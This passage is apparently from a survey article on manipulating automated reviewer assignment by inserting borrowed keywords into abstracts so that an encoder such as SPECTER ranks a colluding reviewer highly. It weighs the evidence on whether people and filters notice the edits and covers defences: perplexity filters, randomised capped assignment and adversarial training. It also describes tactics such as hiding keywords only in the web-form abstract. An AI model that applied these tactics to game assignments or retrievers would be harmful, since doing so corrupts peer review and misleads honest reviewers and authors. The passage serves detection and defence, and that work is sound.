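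Neither study shows that anyone has manipulated a real assignment in this way. Researchers have reported collusion rings in computer architecture and machine learning, and Hsieh and colleagues think attacks like theirs may already be happening. But they warn against treating a high similarity score in the NeurIPS data as a sign of collusion. An honest reviewer who works on the paper's subject would have a high score too.

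## Whether human readers and automatic filters notice

Colluders also need the honest reviewers on the panel to overlook the edits. If those reviewers recognise the manipulation, the authors risk rejection or lasting damage to their reputation. Two experiments tested what readers notice. The evidence on automatic filters is less direct because it comes mainly from search and product ranking.

### An experiment with machine-learning reviewers

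Hsieh and colleagues recruited 59 people at several US universities, and one withdrew at the end. The other 58 all had a PhD or were studying for one, and had reviewed for an AI conference in the past five years. The researchers registered their question and design in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

The experiment used two versions of 914 real machine-learning papers. In the edited version, the automatic attack had moved a reviewer from rank 101 into the top five. In the control version, a language model had only paraphrased the abstract. Each participant read two papers. For each one, the edited or control pool was chosen at random, and software then picked the paper in that pool closest to the participant's own work.

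Participants skimmed each paper for about ten minutes, answered three yes-or-no questions, and explained any "No" answers. They learned only afterwards that the study was about manipulation. The table shows how often they answered "No".

| Question | Edited | Paraphrased only | Adjusted p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you review this paper? | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Is the abstract consistent with the paper? | 24.2% | 6.3% | 0.03 | 0.74 |
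| Does the abstract seem coherent? | 25.8% | 14.6% | 0.255 | 0.27 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the editing had no effect. Asking three questions makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance, so Hsieh and colleagues adjusted the p-values upwards. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in consistency is significant.

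The study produced 67 reviews of edited abstracts and 49 of paraphrased ones, which served as the control group. The percentages in the table fit 66 and 48 answers better, so one answer per group is probably missing. If so, readers found the edited abstract inconsistent with its paper in 16 of 66 reviews, compared with 3 of 48 for paraphrased abstracts. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 30, so readers did notice something. The interval should probably be a little wider, because most participants wrote two reviews and a critical reader would count twice.

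### Why the coherence result does not show that the texts are alike

The difference in coherence is 11 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 26, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a large one.

Power is the probability that a study of a given size finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. If the true rates were 25.8% and 14.6%, a study this small would miss the difference almost 75% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 reviews in each group.

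To show that edited and paraphrased abstracts are practically equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they would still consider negligible, say 5 points either way. The whole confidence interval would then have to lie within that range. Even that would show only that readers find the two kinds of abstract equally coherent. Readers could still tell the abstracts apart in another way, as the consistency answers suggest they can.

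### What the readers complained about

Hsieh and colleagues sorted the written comments into five types. The percentages are out of all reviews in each group, and one comment can count under several types.

| Complaint | Edited | Paraphrased only |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 25.4% | 8.2% |
| Content never mentioned in the paper | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Nonsensical or incorrect claims | 10.4% | 4.1% |
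| Abrupt transitions or poor organisation | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Abstract not representative of the paper | 4.5% | 2.0% |

Every type of complaint was more common for edited abstracts, but the difference in the last two rows is only three reviews against one. The language model could have introduced some of the problems that reviewers found in paraphrased abstracts. Hsieh and colleagues checked the original abstracts and found at least one complaint of each type that also applied to the original.

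They also looked for comments about problems caused by the attack. Among the reviews of edited abstracts, 6% mentioned a problem related to the added sentence about the reviewer's subject, and 16% (about 11 of 67) mentioned one related to the inserted keywords. The 16% is the closest available estimate of how often readers notice the keywords, but every edited abstract came from the full attack, and none had keywords alone. Another 82% of reviews mentioned neither problem, which apparently includes reviews with no complaint at all.

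No participant suggested that anyone had manipulated an abstract on purpose. The survey never asked about this, which weakens the evidence, but conferences don't normally ask their reviewers either, so the survey was realistic in that respect. Zero cases in 67 reviews is also consistent with a true rate as high as 4%. At that rate, at least one of four honest reviewers, judging independently, would become suspicious about 15% of the time.

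A complaint about consistency is poor evidence against any particular author. Suppose ten of 1,000 submissions have edited abstracts and one reviewer checks each submission. At the rates in the experiment, the reviewers would call about two of the ten inconsistent, along with 62 of the 990 honest ones. About 96% of the complaints would concern honest authors. Hsieh and colleagues argue that colluders have plausible deniability because careless writing or an author's limited English can cause the same problems.

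### How the design may have affected the result

Hsieh and colleagues think their experiment exaggerates how noticeable the attack is. Nobody checked the edited abstracts before participants saw them, whereas a real author would at least read the result. The researchers also requested 12 keywords instead of the 10 in the main tests. The rest of each paper stayed the same, so a borrowed term could appear only in the abstract. The questions also directed participants' attention to the abstract, which reviewers might otherwise read quickly.

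Other features could have had the opposite effect. Ten minutes is much less than the hours a full review can take, and participants could not confer with other reviewers. Some may have taken part only for the $20 payment.

The control abstracts were paraphrased only once, while the attack usually rewrites an abstract more than once, so some of the complaints about style may come from repeated rewriting. A fairer control would rewrite each abstract as many times as the attack does, without adding borrowed content.

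The software also matched papers to participants differently in the two groups, comparing each participant's work with the edited text in one and the paraphrased text in the other. Some participants may have received an edited paper partly because of its borrowed words, and they would be well placed to notice a misused term. The same would happen at a real conference, which makes the test more realistic.

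### A smaller test that asked about manipulation

Eisenhofer and colleagues surveyed 21 security researchers, mostly PhD students, seven of whom had never written a review. Each chose one paper from a list of seven without knowing whether they would get the original or a version edited to mislead a topic model. Nine read an original and 12 read an edited version.

Participants first wrote a short review and rated the paper's organisation, clarity, references, writing and formatting. They could not change these answers later. The researchers then asked how likely it was, on a scale from 1 to 5, that an automated system had manipulated the paper. This order let them record the impressions of unsuspecting readers before testing whether a direct question helped readers detect manipulation.

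The ratings in the first stage were similar for both kinds of paper. In the second, nobody gave a 5, but one of the 12 edited papers and two of the nine originals received a 4. These three suspected papers give a precision of 33% and a recall of 8%. The one correct suspicion was a lucky guess, because the reader's reasons were missing references and repetitive text, neither of which came from the attack. The same reader had noticed a planted spelling mistake and some machine-written text but had not taken them as signs of manipulation.

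Because only 12 papers were edited, a recall of 8% is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 38%. The changes were spread over whole papers of about 7,600 words, where they are easier to miss than in a 200-word abstract. Hsieh and colleagues had more participants, all with reviewing experience, but didn't ask them about manipulation. Neither study tested whether informed readers can recognise an abstract edited to mislead an embedding model.

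### Filters for improbable wording

An automatic filter gives each text a score and flags those beyond a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more edited texts but also flags more clean ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean texts flagged.

The most common score is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the text. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

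$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Because perplexity is an average, a few odd words hardly change it. In a 200-token abstract with a perplexity of 20, one token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises the perplexity to about 21. Ten such tokens raise it to about 31, which may still be normal for a technical abstract.

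*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes comparing the perplexity of two parts of the same text, since a planted string often makes one part much less fluent than the other. It sets the threshold from the scores of texts known to be clean. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores flags about 5% of similar clean texts. The comparison should work best when the inserted words are all in one place, because keywords scattered through an abstract could raise the perplexity of both parts by similar amounts.

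*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on passages planted in search collections. With the dense retriever DPR, the filter removed at least 99.6% of the passages from two attacks that produce garbled strings. For a third attack, whose passages read more naturally, it removed 21% to 62%, depending on the dataset.

Their own filter looks only at the words that matter most to the similarity score:

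1. Use gradients to find up to ten tokens with the most influence on the similarity between the passage and the query.
2. Hide each of these tokens in turn and let BERT estimate the probability of the original token from its context.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the passage if this average is below a threshold, by default a tenth of the typical value for relevant passages.

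This avoids the dilution that weakens perplexity, and it removed at least 99.9% of the passages from all three attacks. The average probability was below 0.1% for planted passages and about 14% or more for genuine ones.

The filter also removed useful passages. On MS MARCO without any attack, a standard measure of search quality fell from 0.171 to 0.132 or lower. Kim and colleagues note that relevant documents can contain rare but important words that are hard to predict. Abstracts contain many such words. The filter might flag "manifold" in "privacy concerns have increased manifold", because BERT would probably predict a more common adverb, but it might also flag a correct technical term in an honest abstract. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss naturally written documents that no search program has optimised.

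Fluent edits are generally harder to flag. On one dataset in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), using perplexity to pick the planted passage from a pair of one planted and one clean passage worked only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Filters for rare words, repeated words and known tokens

A filter can also look for words that are unusual in the collection. If $n_w$ of $N$ documents contain the word $w$, its rarity is $\log(N/n_w)$, and the filter averages this over the text. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tried such filters on planted documents about breaking into computer systems. Words such as "exfiltration" stand out in an encyclopedia but not in a forum for security specialists. Thornton reports that detection was 13 to 62 times harder in one collection than in the other, though this part of the study was small and exploratory. A machine-learning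 conference resembles the specialist forum, because an attacker who borrows "manifold" from another paper adds a word that many honest abstracts contain.

Repetition is easier to measure. Suppose a word normally makes up 0.5% of the text in abstracts, so that a 200-word abstract contains it once on average. If its occurrences were independent, only about 0.4% of abstracts would contain it five times or more. But a paper about manifolds naturally repeats the word "manifold", so a filter has to allow for a text's subject or it will flag honest authors. In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) note that spam filters could catch keyword stuffing. A repetition filter might catch three copies of a query in a short passage, but it has little repetition to detect when an attacker adds ten different words once each.

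The simplest filter is a list of known anomalous tokens. An operator could search for sticky tokens in the model it uses and flag texts that contain several copies of one. A single copy should not trigger the filter, since some sticky tokens are ordinary words. The list would be specific to that model, and it would not catch words borrowed from a target text, because those are normal tokens.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

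*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of detection rates. It covers product descriptions that sellers edit to raise their rank when a language model ranks products, so the rates may not carry over to embeddings. One filter was a list of promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice". The other was a language model that judged whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system. The word list flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions, and the researchers set the judge's threshold to match that rate.

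| Descriptions | Word list | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 6% | 6% |
| With strings found by gradient search | 3–54% | 55–100% |
| With text added by a language model | 37–44% | 15–60% |
| Fully rewritten (six strongest styles) | 19–74% | 10–76% |

The ranges cover different methods of the same type. The two filters often caught different edits, so using both would catch more, but together they flagged 10% of the original descriptions. Perplexity exposed only the strings from gradient search. All the other edits in the table made the descriptions more predictable than the originals.

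The judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random edited text higher than a random original, made it look better than it was in use. For one style of rewriting, the AUC was 0.91, but the judge flagged only 31% of those rewrites at the 6% false-alarm rate. At a conference with 10,000 submissions, the judge would flag about 600 honest abstracts at that same rate.

Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. When Nimase and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of the originals in four datasets, it flagged 43% of the originals in a fifth. A conference would therefore have to set its threshold on its own past abstracts, and perhaps separately for each field.

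The abstracts released by Hsieh and colleagues would allow a direct test of filters on reviewer assignment, because they include an edited and a paraphrased version for each of the 914 papers. A filter should be able to tell these two versions apart. If it only distinguished the edited abstracts from the originals, it might be detecting the use of a language model, which many honest authors also use to polish their writing.

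## Countermeasures and what is known from systems in use

Filters flag too many honest abstracts to prove an attack on their own, so organisers have mainly tried to limit the effect of a high similarity score by partly randomising which reviewers get which papers. Large conferences already use randomised assignment, although AAAI adopted its latest version to counter false bids rather than keyword insertion. Researchers have also trained encoders on attacked texts.

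### A cap on the probability of assignment

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a limit on the probability that any reviewer receives any paper. The program chooses a probability $x_{p,r}$ for each paper $p$ and reviewer $r$, and maximises the expected total similarity

$$\sum_{p,r} S_{p,r}\,x_{p,r} \qquad \text{with } 0 \le x_{p,r} \le Q ,$$

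where $S_{p,r}$ is the similarity score and $Q$ is the cap. A paper's probabilities have to add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and a reviewer's probabilities can't add up to more than their workload limit.

In the invented example below, a paper needs three reviewers, and reviewer A is a colluder whose attack worked perfectly. The example leaves out workload limits.

| Reviewer | Score | Probability without a cap | Probability with a cap of 0.5 |
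|---|---|---|---|
| A (colluder) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.88 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.86 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.84 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.82 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |

The cap halves A's chance, and a higher score would not raise that chance. If 100 colluding pairs each carried out a perfect attack, at most 50 would succeed on average. The guarantee holds no matter how the colluders raised the score, so it covers inserted keywords as well as false bids.

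The software draws the actual assignment in steps, because drawing each reviewer separately could give a paper six reviewers or none. At each step, it finds a closed loop of papers and reviewers whose assignment probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and shifts probability around the loop until at least one value reaches 0 or 1. It picks the direction of each shift at random, with odds that preserve every reviewer's overall probability of assignment.

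Even with a cap of 0.5, a successful colluder has a much higher chance of being assigned the paper than they would naturally, which for someone at rank 101 is practically zero. The cap also helps weaker attacks, since a colluder who only reached fifth place in the example would have a 50% chance of being assigned. In the SPECTER simulations, 89% of the attacks from rank 101 reached the top three and 93% reached the top five. For papers with three reviewers and no workload limits, the cap would therefore cut the assignment rate from 89% to between 46% and 50%.

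Colluders can also try again at another conference. With two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, they would succeed at least once 75% of the time. Two colluding reviewers on the same paper are a greater danger, because together they could outvote an honest third. Jecmen and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to limit the probability that arbitrary pairs of reviewers are assigned the same paper. However, when reviewers are divided into separate groups, such as institutions, their method can efficiently ensure that no two members of a group review the same paper.

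### What the cap costs honest users

In the example, the expected total similarity falls from 2.64 to 2.55, a loss of 3.4%. The loss was larger on a dataset reconstructed from ICLR 2018, where Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best possible total with a cap of 0.5.

Hsieh and colleagues say that laboratory tests and real deployments found very little loss, while Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, give a range of 5% to 15%. The cap probably explains much of this gap. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, tested the same method with a cap of 0.9 and lost only 0.5% on their ICLR 2018 data. But a cap of 0.9 still lets a perfect attack succeed nine times in ten, and a conference that wants the stronger protection of a 0.5 cap can't also have the small loss measured at 0.9.

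The similarity score is only a rough guide to expertise, so a 9% loss of similarity doesn't mean that reviews become 9% worse. The loss may also vary between papers. A paper on a popular subject has many suitable reviewers, so replacing some of them matters little. But if only three people in the pool understand a niche paper, a cap of 0.5 gives it 1.5 of them on average.

### Spreading the probability further

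The cap alone can leave assignments less random than they could be at the same total similarity. Suppose three papers and three reviewers share a subject, every pair has the same similarity score, and each paper needs one reviewer. With a cap of 0.5, the program may choose each paper's reviewer from only two of the three, with equal probability. Choosing equally among all three would give the same total similarity and lower a colluder's chance of getting the target paper from one half to one third.

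Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, solved this by giving diminishing credit for each further unit of probability. One version replaces $x$ in the total with

$$f(x) = x - \beta x^2 .$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, assigning one reviewer with probability 1 gives a credit of 0.9 times the score. Splitting the place equally between two reviewers with the same score gives 0.95 times the score, so the program favors splitting it.

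This preference weakens as one reviewer's lead grows. If two reviewers with scores of 0.90 and 0.85 compete for one place, the best split gives the leader a probability of about 0.63. If the second reviewer scores 0.80, the leader's probability rises to about 0.76, and if the second scores 0.70, it reaches the cap. An attacker can therefore increase the chance of assignment by pushing the score further above the rivals' scores, and only the cap is guaranteed to limit that chance when the attack is perfect.

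### The assignment at AAAI 2026

Xu and colleagues report that several meetings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, had used the capped method, and that OpenReview had built it into its platform. But AAAI 2025 used the ordinary assignment without randomisation. In *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the next meeting adopted a new algorithm that combines a cap with diminishing credit. They cite the growing size of the conference and the need for robustness against "manipulative bids", but don't mention edited abstracts.

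The new algorithm also rewards assignments that give a paper reviewers from different regions. It penalises assigning past co-authors to the same paper, and assigning two people to each other's papers after both bid for them. In the first phase, with 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers, these reciprocal pairs fell from 950 to zero, and pairs of past co-authors on the same paper fell from 1,028 to 158. The assignment kept 97.2% of the best possible total similarity in the first phase and 97.6% in the second.

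The penalty for reciprocal pairs would not stop colluders who use keywords and leave their bids blank. The cap would limit them, but Cui and colleagues don't say what cap AAAI used. Their tests in the longer paper used a cap of 0.9. The 2.8% loss in the first phase is therefore no evidence that a strict cap would cause an equally small loss.

AAAI's scoring formula helps to explain the concern about bids. The organisers raised the content score to a power that depends on the bid, with an exponent of 1 for no bid and 0.25 for "eager". An eager bid therefore turns a score of 0.60 into

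$$0.60^{0.25} \approx 0.88 .$$

Without a bid, an author would have to raise the content score by 0.28 to get the same result. More than half of the 16,010 reviewers with at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid for. At a conference with such a formula, keyword insertion is probably most useful when combined with a false bid.

In the second phase, AAAI changed the content score to 0.7 times the text similarity plus 0.3 times a score for matching subject areas. The organisers did this for accuracy, because they had found that OpenReview's text model didn't fully capture the subject area, but it could also improve security. Suppose a colluder from another field has a text score of 0.92 and a subject score of 0.2, while an honest rival has 0.88 and 0.9. The colluder's combined score is 0.704 and the rival's is 0.886. But if the colluder can also raise their subject score to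 0.9 by claiming the right subject, their combined score becomes 0.914, which is higher than the rival's. Hsieh and colleagues warn that people can game declared subject areas too.

### Training the encoder on attacked texts

Randomised assignment leaves the encoder as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training tries to fix the encoder by adding attacked texts to its training data. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested it on a dense retriever, a version of E5 with mean pooling, and on a re-ranker. For most attacks, they made an edited version $d'$ of each training passage $d$ and added a penalty if the edit raised its score for the query $q$:

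$$w\,\max\{0,\; s(q,d') - s(q,d)\}^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If an edit raises a score from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, the penalty is $0.01w$. When they inserted the query itself into an irrelevant passage, they penalised the model only if that passage scored above a relevant one. This lets the inserted words raise the score somewhat, which is sensible because a passage that contains the query's words may be slightly more relevant.

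The table gives the retriever's results at medium training strength. The second column shows how often an irrelevant passage ranked first after the query was inserted into it. The third shows how often adding an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score. The fourth shows the average number of token swaps a gradient-guided attack needed to rank an irrelevant passage first. Search quality is averaged over several test collections, on a scale from 0 to 100.

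| Training | Query inserted | Sentence inserted | Edits needed | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked texts | 4.3% | 31.2% | 16.2 | 57.0 |
| Swapped tokens | 3.7% | 30.2% | 18.4 | 56.8 |
| Inserted text | 1.7% | 10.2% | 16.0 | 57.0 |
| Combination | 1.3% | 10.4% | 24.2 | 57.7 |

In tests, training on inserted text cut the success of query insertion by about 60% without harming search quality. Training that also included misspellings and small changes to the input vectors reduced it further and slightly improved search. To use either defense, the operator would have to retrain the encoder and recompute every embedding.

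Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against different kinds. Training on swapped tokens barely reduced the success of query insertion, and training on inserted text made token swaps no harder. Protection carried over better between similar attacks. Training on crude edits such as misspellings and repeated words raised the number of token swaps an attack needed to 20.3, more than training on token swaps did. Training the retriever to score paraphrases alike had little effect on either query insertion or token swaps.

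No method stopped the token swaps, which eventually succeeded in every case against the retriever. Tamber and colleagues let their search run for up to 512 steps and test up to 256 candidates at each step, which allows far more editing than an author could hide in an abstract. The number of edits an attack needs is therefore a more useful measure here than its success rate.

Training on inserted text helped the re-ranker much more. The success rate of query insertion fell from 3.1% to 0.03%, perhaps because a re-ranker processes the query and passage together and can learn to detect a bare copy of the query. But the re-ranker also used a newer and larger language model, so its design may not explain the whole difference. It also became slightly more vulnerable to token swaps.

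These experiments don't cover reviewer assignment. The keyword attack on SPECTER searches for words and then inserts them, so it combines features of two attacks that needed different training. To protect SPECTER, researchers could insert words from an uncited paper into the query paper's abstract and penalise the encoder if the uncited paper then scored above the cited one. They would have to repeat the keyword search on the retrained encoder, because attackers with the new weights would do the same.

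### Changes at OpenReview

Hsieh and colleagues exploited OpenReview's text matching and told the platform about the attack before submitting their paper. They report that OpenReview has since made safeguards available to all conference organisers, and that one major conference has used them and others have expressed interest. They don't name the conference, say which safeguards it used, or give success rates for the attack after the change. Because they recommended the safeguards themselves, a statement from OpenReview or the conference would be valuable independent evidence.

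They recommend measures including randomised assignment, longer reviewer profiles and mean aggregation, which made their simulated attacks less successful. For conferences that find the maximum more accurate, they suggest a compromise such as the 75th percentile of the reviewer's similarities. If the reviewer's profile has ten papers, this is close to the third-highest similarity, so the author would have to make the abstract similar to about three papers instead of one. Using the percentile would not help if reviewers could still trim their profiles to a single paper. A minimum profile length would disadvantage honest reviewers who have changed fields and want to remove old papers.

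They also recommend warning reviewers about the attack, but no experiment has tested whether this helps. Reviewers who expect manipulation might catch more edited abstracts, or they might falsely accuse more authors.

Authors type the abstract into a web form, which supplies the text for the similarity score, while reviewers mostly read the PDF. Hsieh and colleagues point out that the two abstracts can differ. A colluder could therefore put the keywords only in the form, where honest reviewers are less likely to see them. The platform could easily close this gap by comparing the two versions automatically and asking authors to correct any large difference. A mismatch alone should not count as misconduct, because honest authors sometimes revise one version and forget the other.

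### Documented abuse concerns bids

There is direct evidence that people have tried to manipulate bids. Jecmen and colleagues quote a report about a computer-science conference where investigators found that authors and committee members had colluded to bid for each other's papers. Xing and Brian describe public posts on social platforms in which reviewers look for "bidding teammates" at a named conference. Each person offers to bid for the other's paper and give it a high score.

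Xing and Brian paraphrased the posts and removed the names of the platform and venues. This protects the people involved but makes the posts hard to check. An offer to collude doesn't prove that anyone received the paper or wrote a dishonest review. A reviewer who already has a partner's paper gains nothing directly from praising it, because the partner decides separately what to write in return. In Xing and Brian's model, such deals between strangers last only if the partners expect to meet again at later deadlines and can punish a broken promise.

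Randomised assignment makes such promises harder to enforce, because the author can't tell whether a partner who doesn't get the paper bid and lost the draw or never bid. This benefit would be smaller for keyword insertion, because the reviewer can read the abstract and use SPECTER's public weights to check that the author did their part.

None of these sources reports a confirmed case of text-matching manipulation at a real conference. In the Kaggle contest, people inserted words to raise a real embedding score, but no reviewers were involved. Conferences may have investigated cases without publishing them, and most investigations have looked at bids, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

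*CABAL* (2026), a simulation study of collusive bidding, notes that earlier work mostly describes attacks, looks for suspicious structures or redesigns the assignment.

### What conference records could reveal

Published acceptance statistics would probably not expose a collusion ring. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002. The detectors they tested also did badly when colluders disguised their bids, spread them around a ring and manipulated the similarity scores. The best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.322 out of a possible 1.

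A conference has more detailed records, so it could recompute each assigned reviewer's rank using their ten most recent papers and compare it with the rank from the profile they chose. It could also compare the submitted abstract with an earlier public version of the paper. If a reviewer ranked third with the submitted abstract and trimmed profile, but 150th with the earlier abstract and full profile, the conference would have good reason to look closer. However, an honest reviewer may have changed fields, and an honest author may have rewritten the abstract.

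Review scores provide a separate check. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) cites work that treats unusually high scores from particular reviewers to particular authors as a sign of collusion. If a reviewer scores a paper far above the other reviewers, and one of that paper's authors does the same for the reviewer's own paper, this would be more suspicious than high text similarity alone.

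Randomised assignment would allow a stronger test for collusion. Among suspicious reviewer-paper pairs with the same probability of assignment, chance decides which papers go to their suspected reviewers. If those reviewers are colluding, the papers assigned to them should be accepted more often than the others. Genuine experts might also like papers close to their own work, so the organisers would need to make the same comparison for unsuspicious pairs with equally high scores.

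The test would need a lot of data. With 100 papers in each group and acceptance rates of 35% and 25%, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 6.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A large conference might have to combine several years of records. Even a clear difference would show only that collusion was common among the suspicious pairs. Proving a particular case would require other evidence, such as messages between the author and the reviewer.
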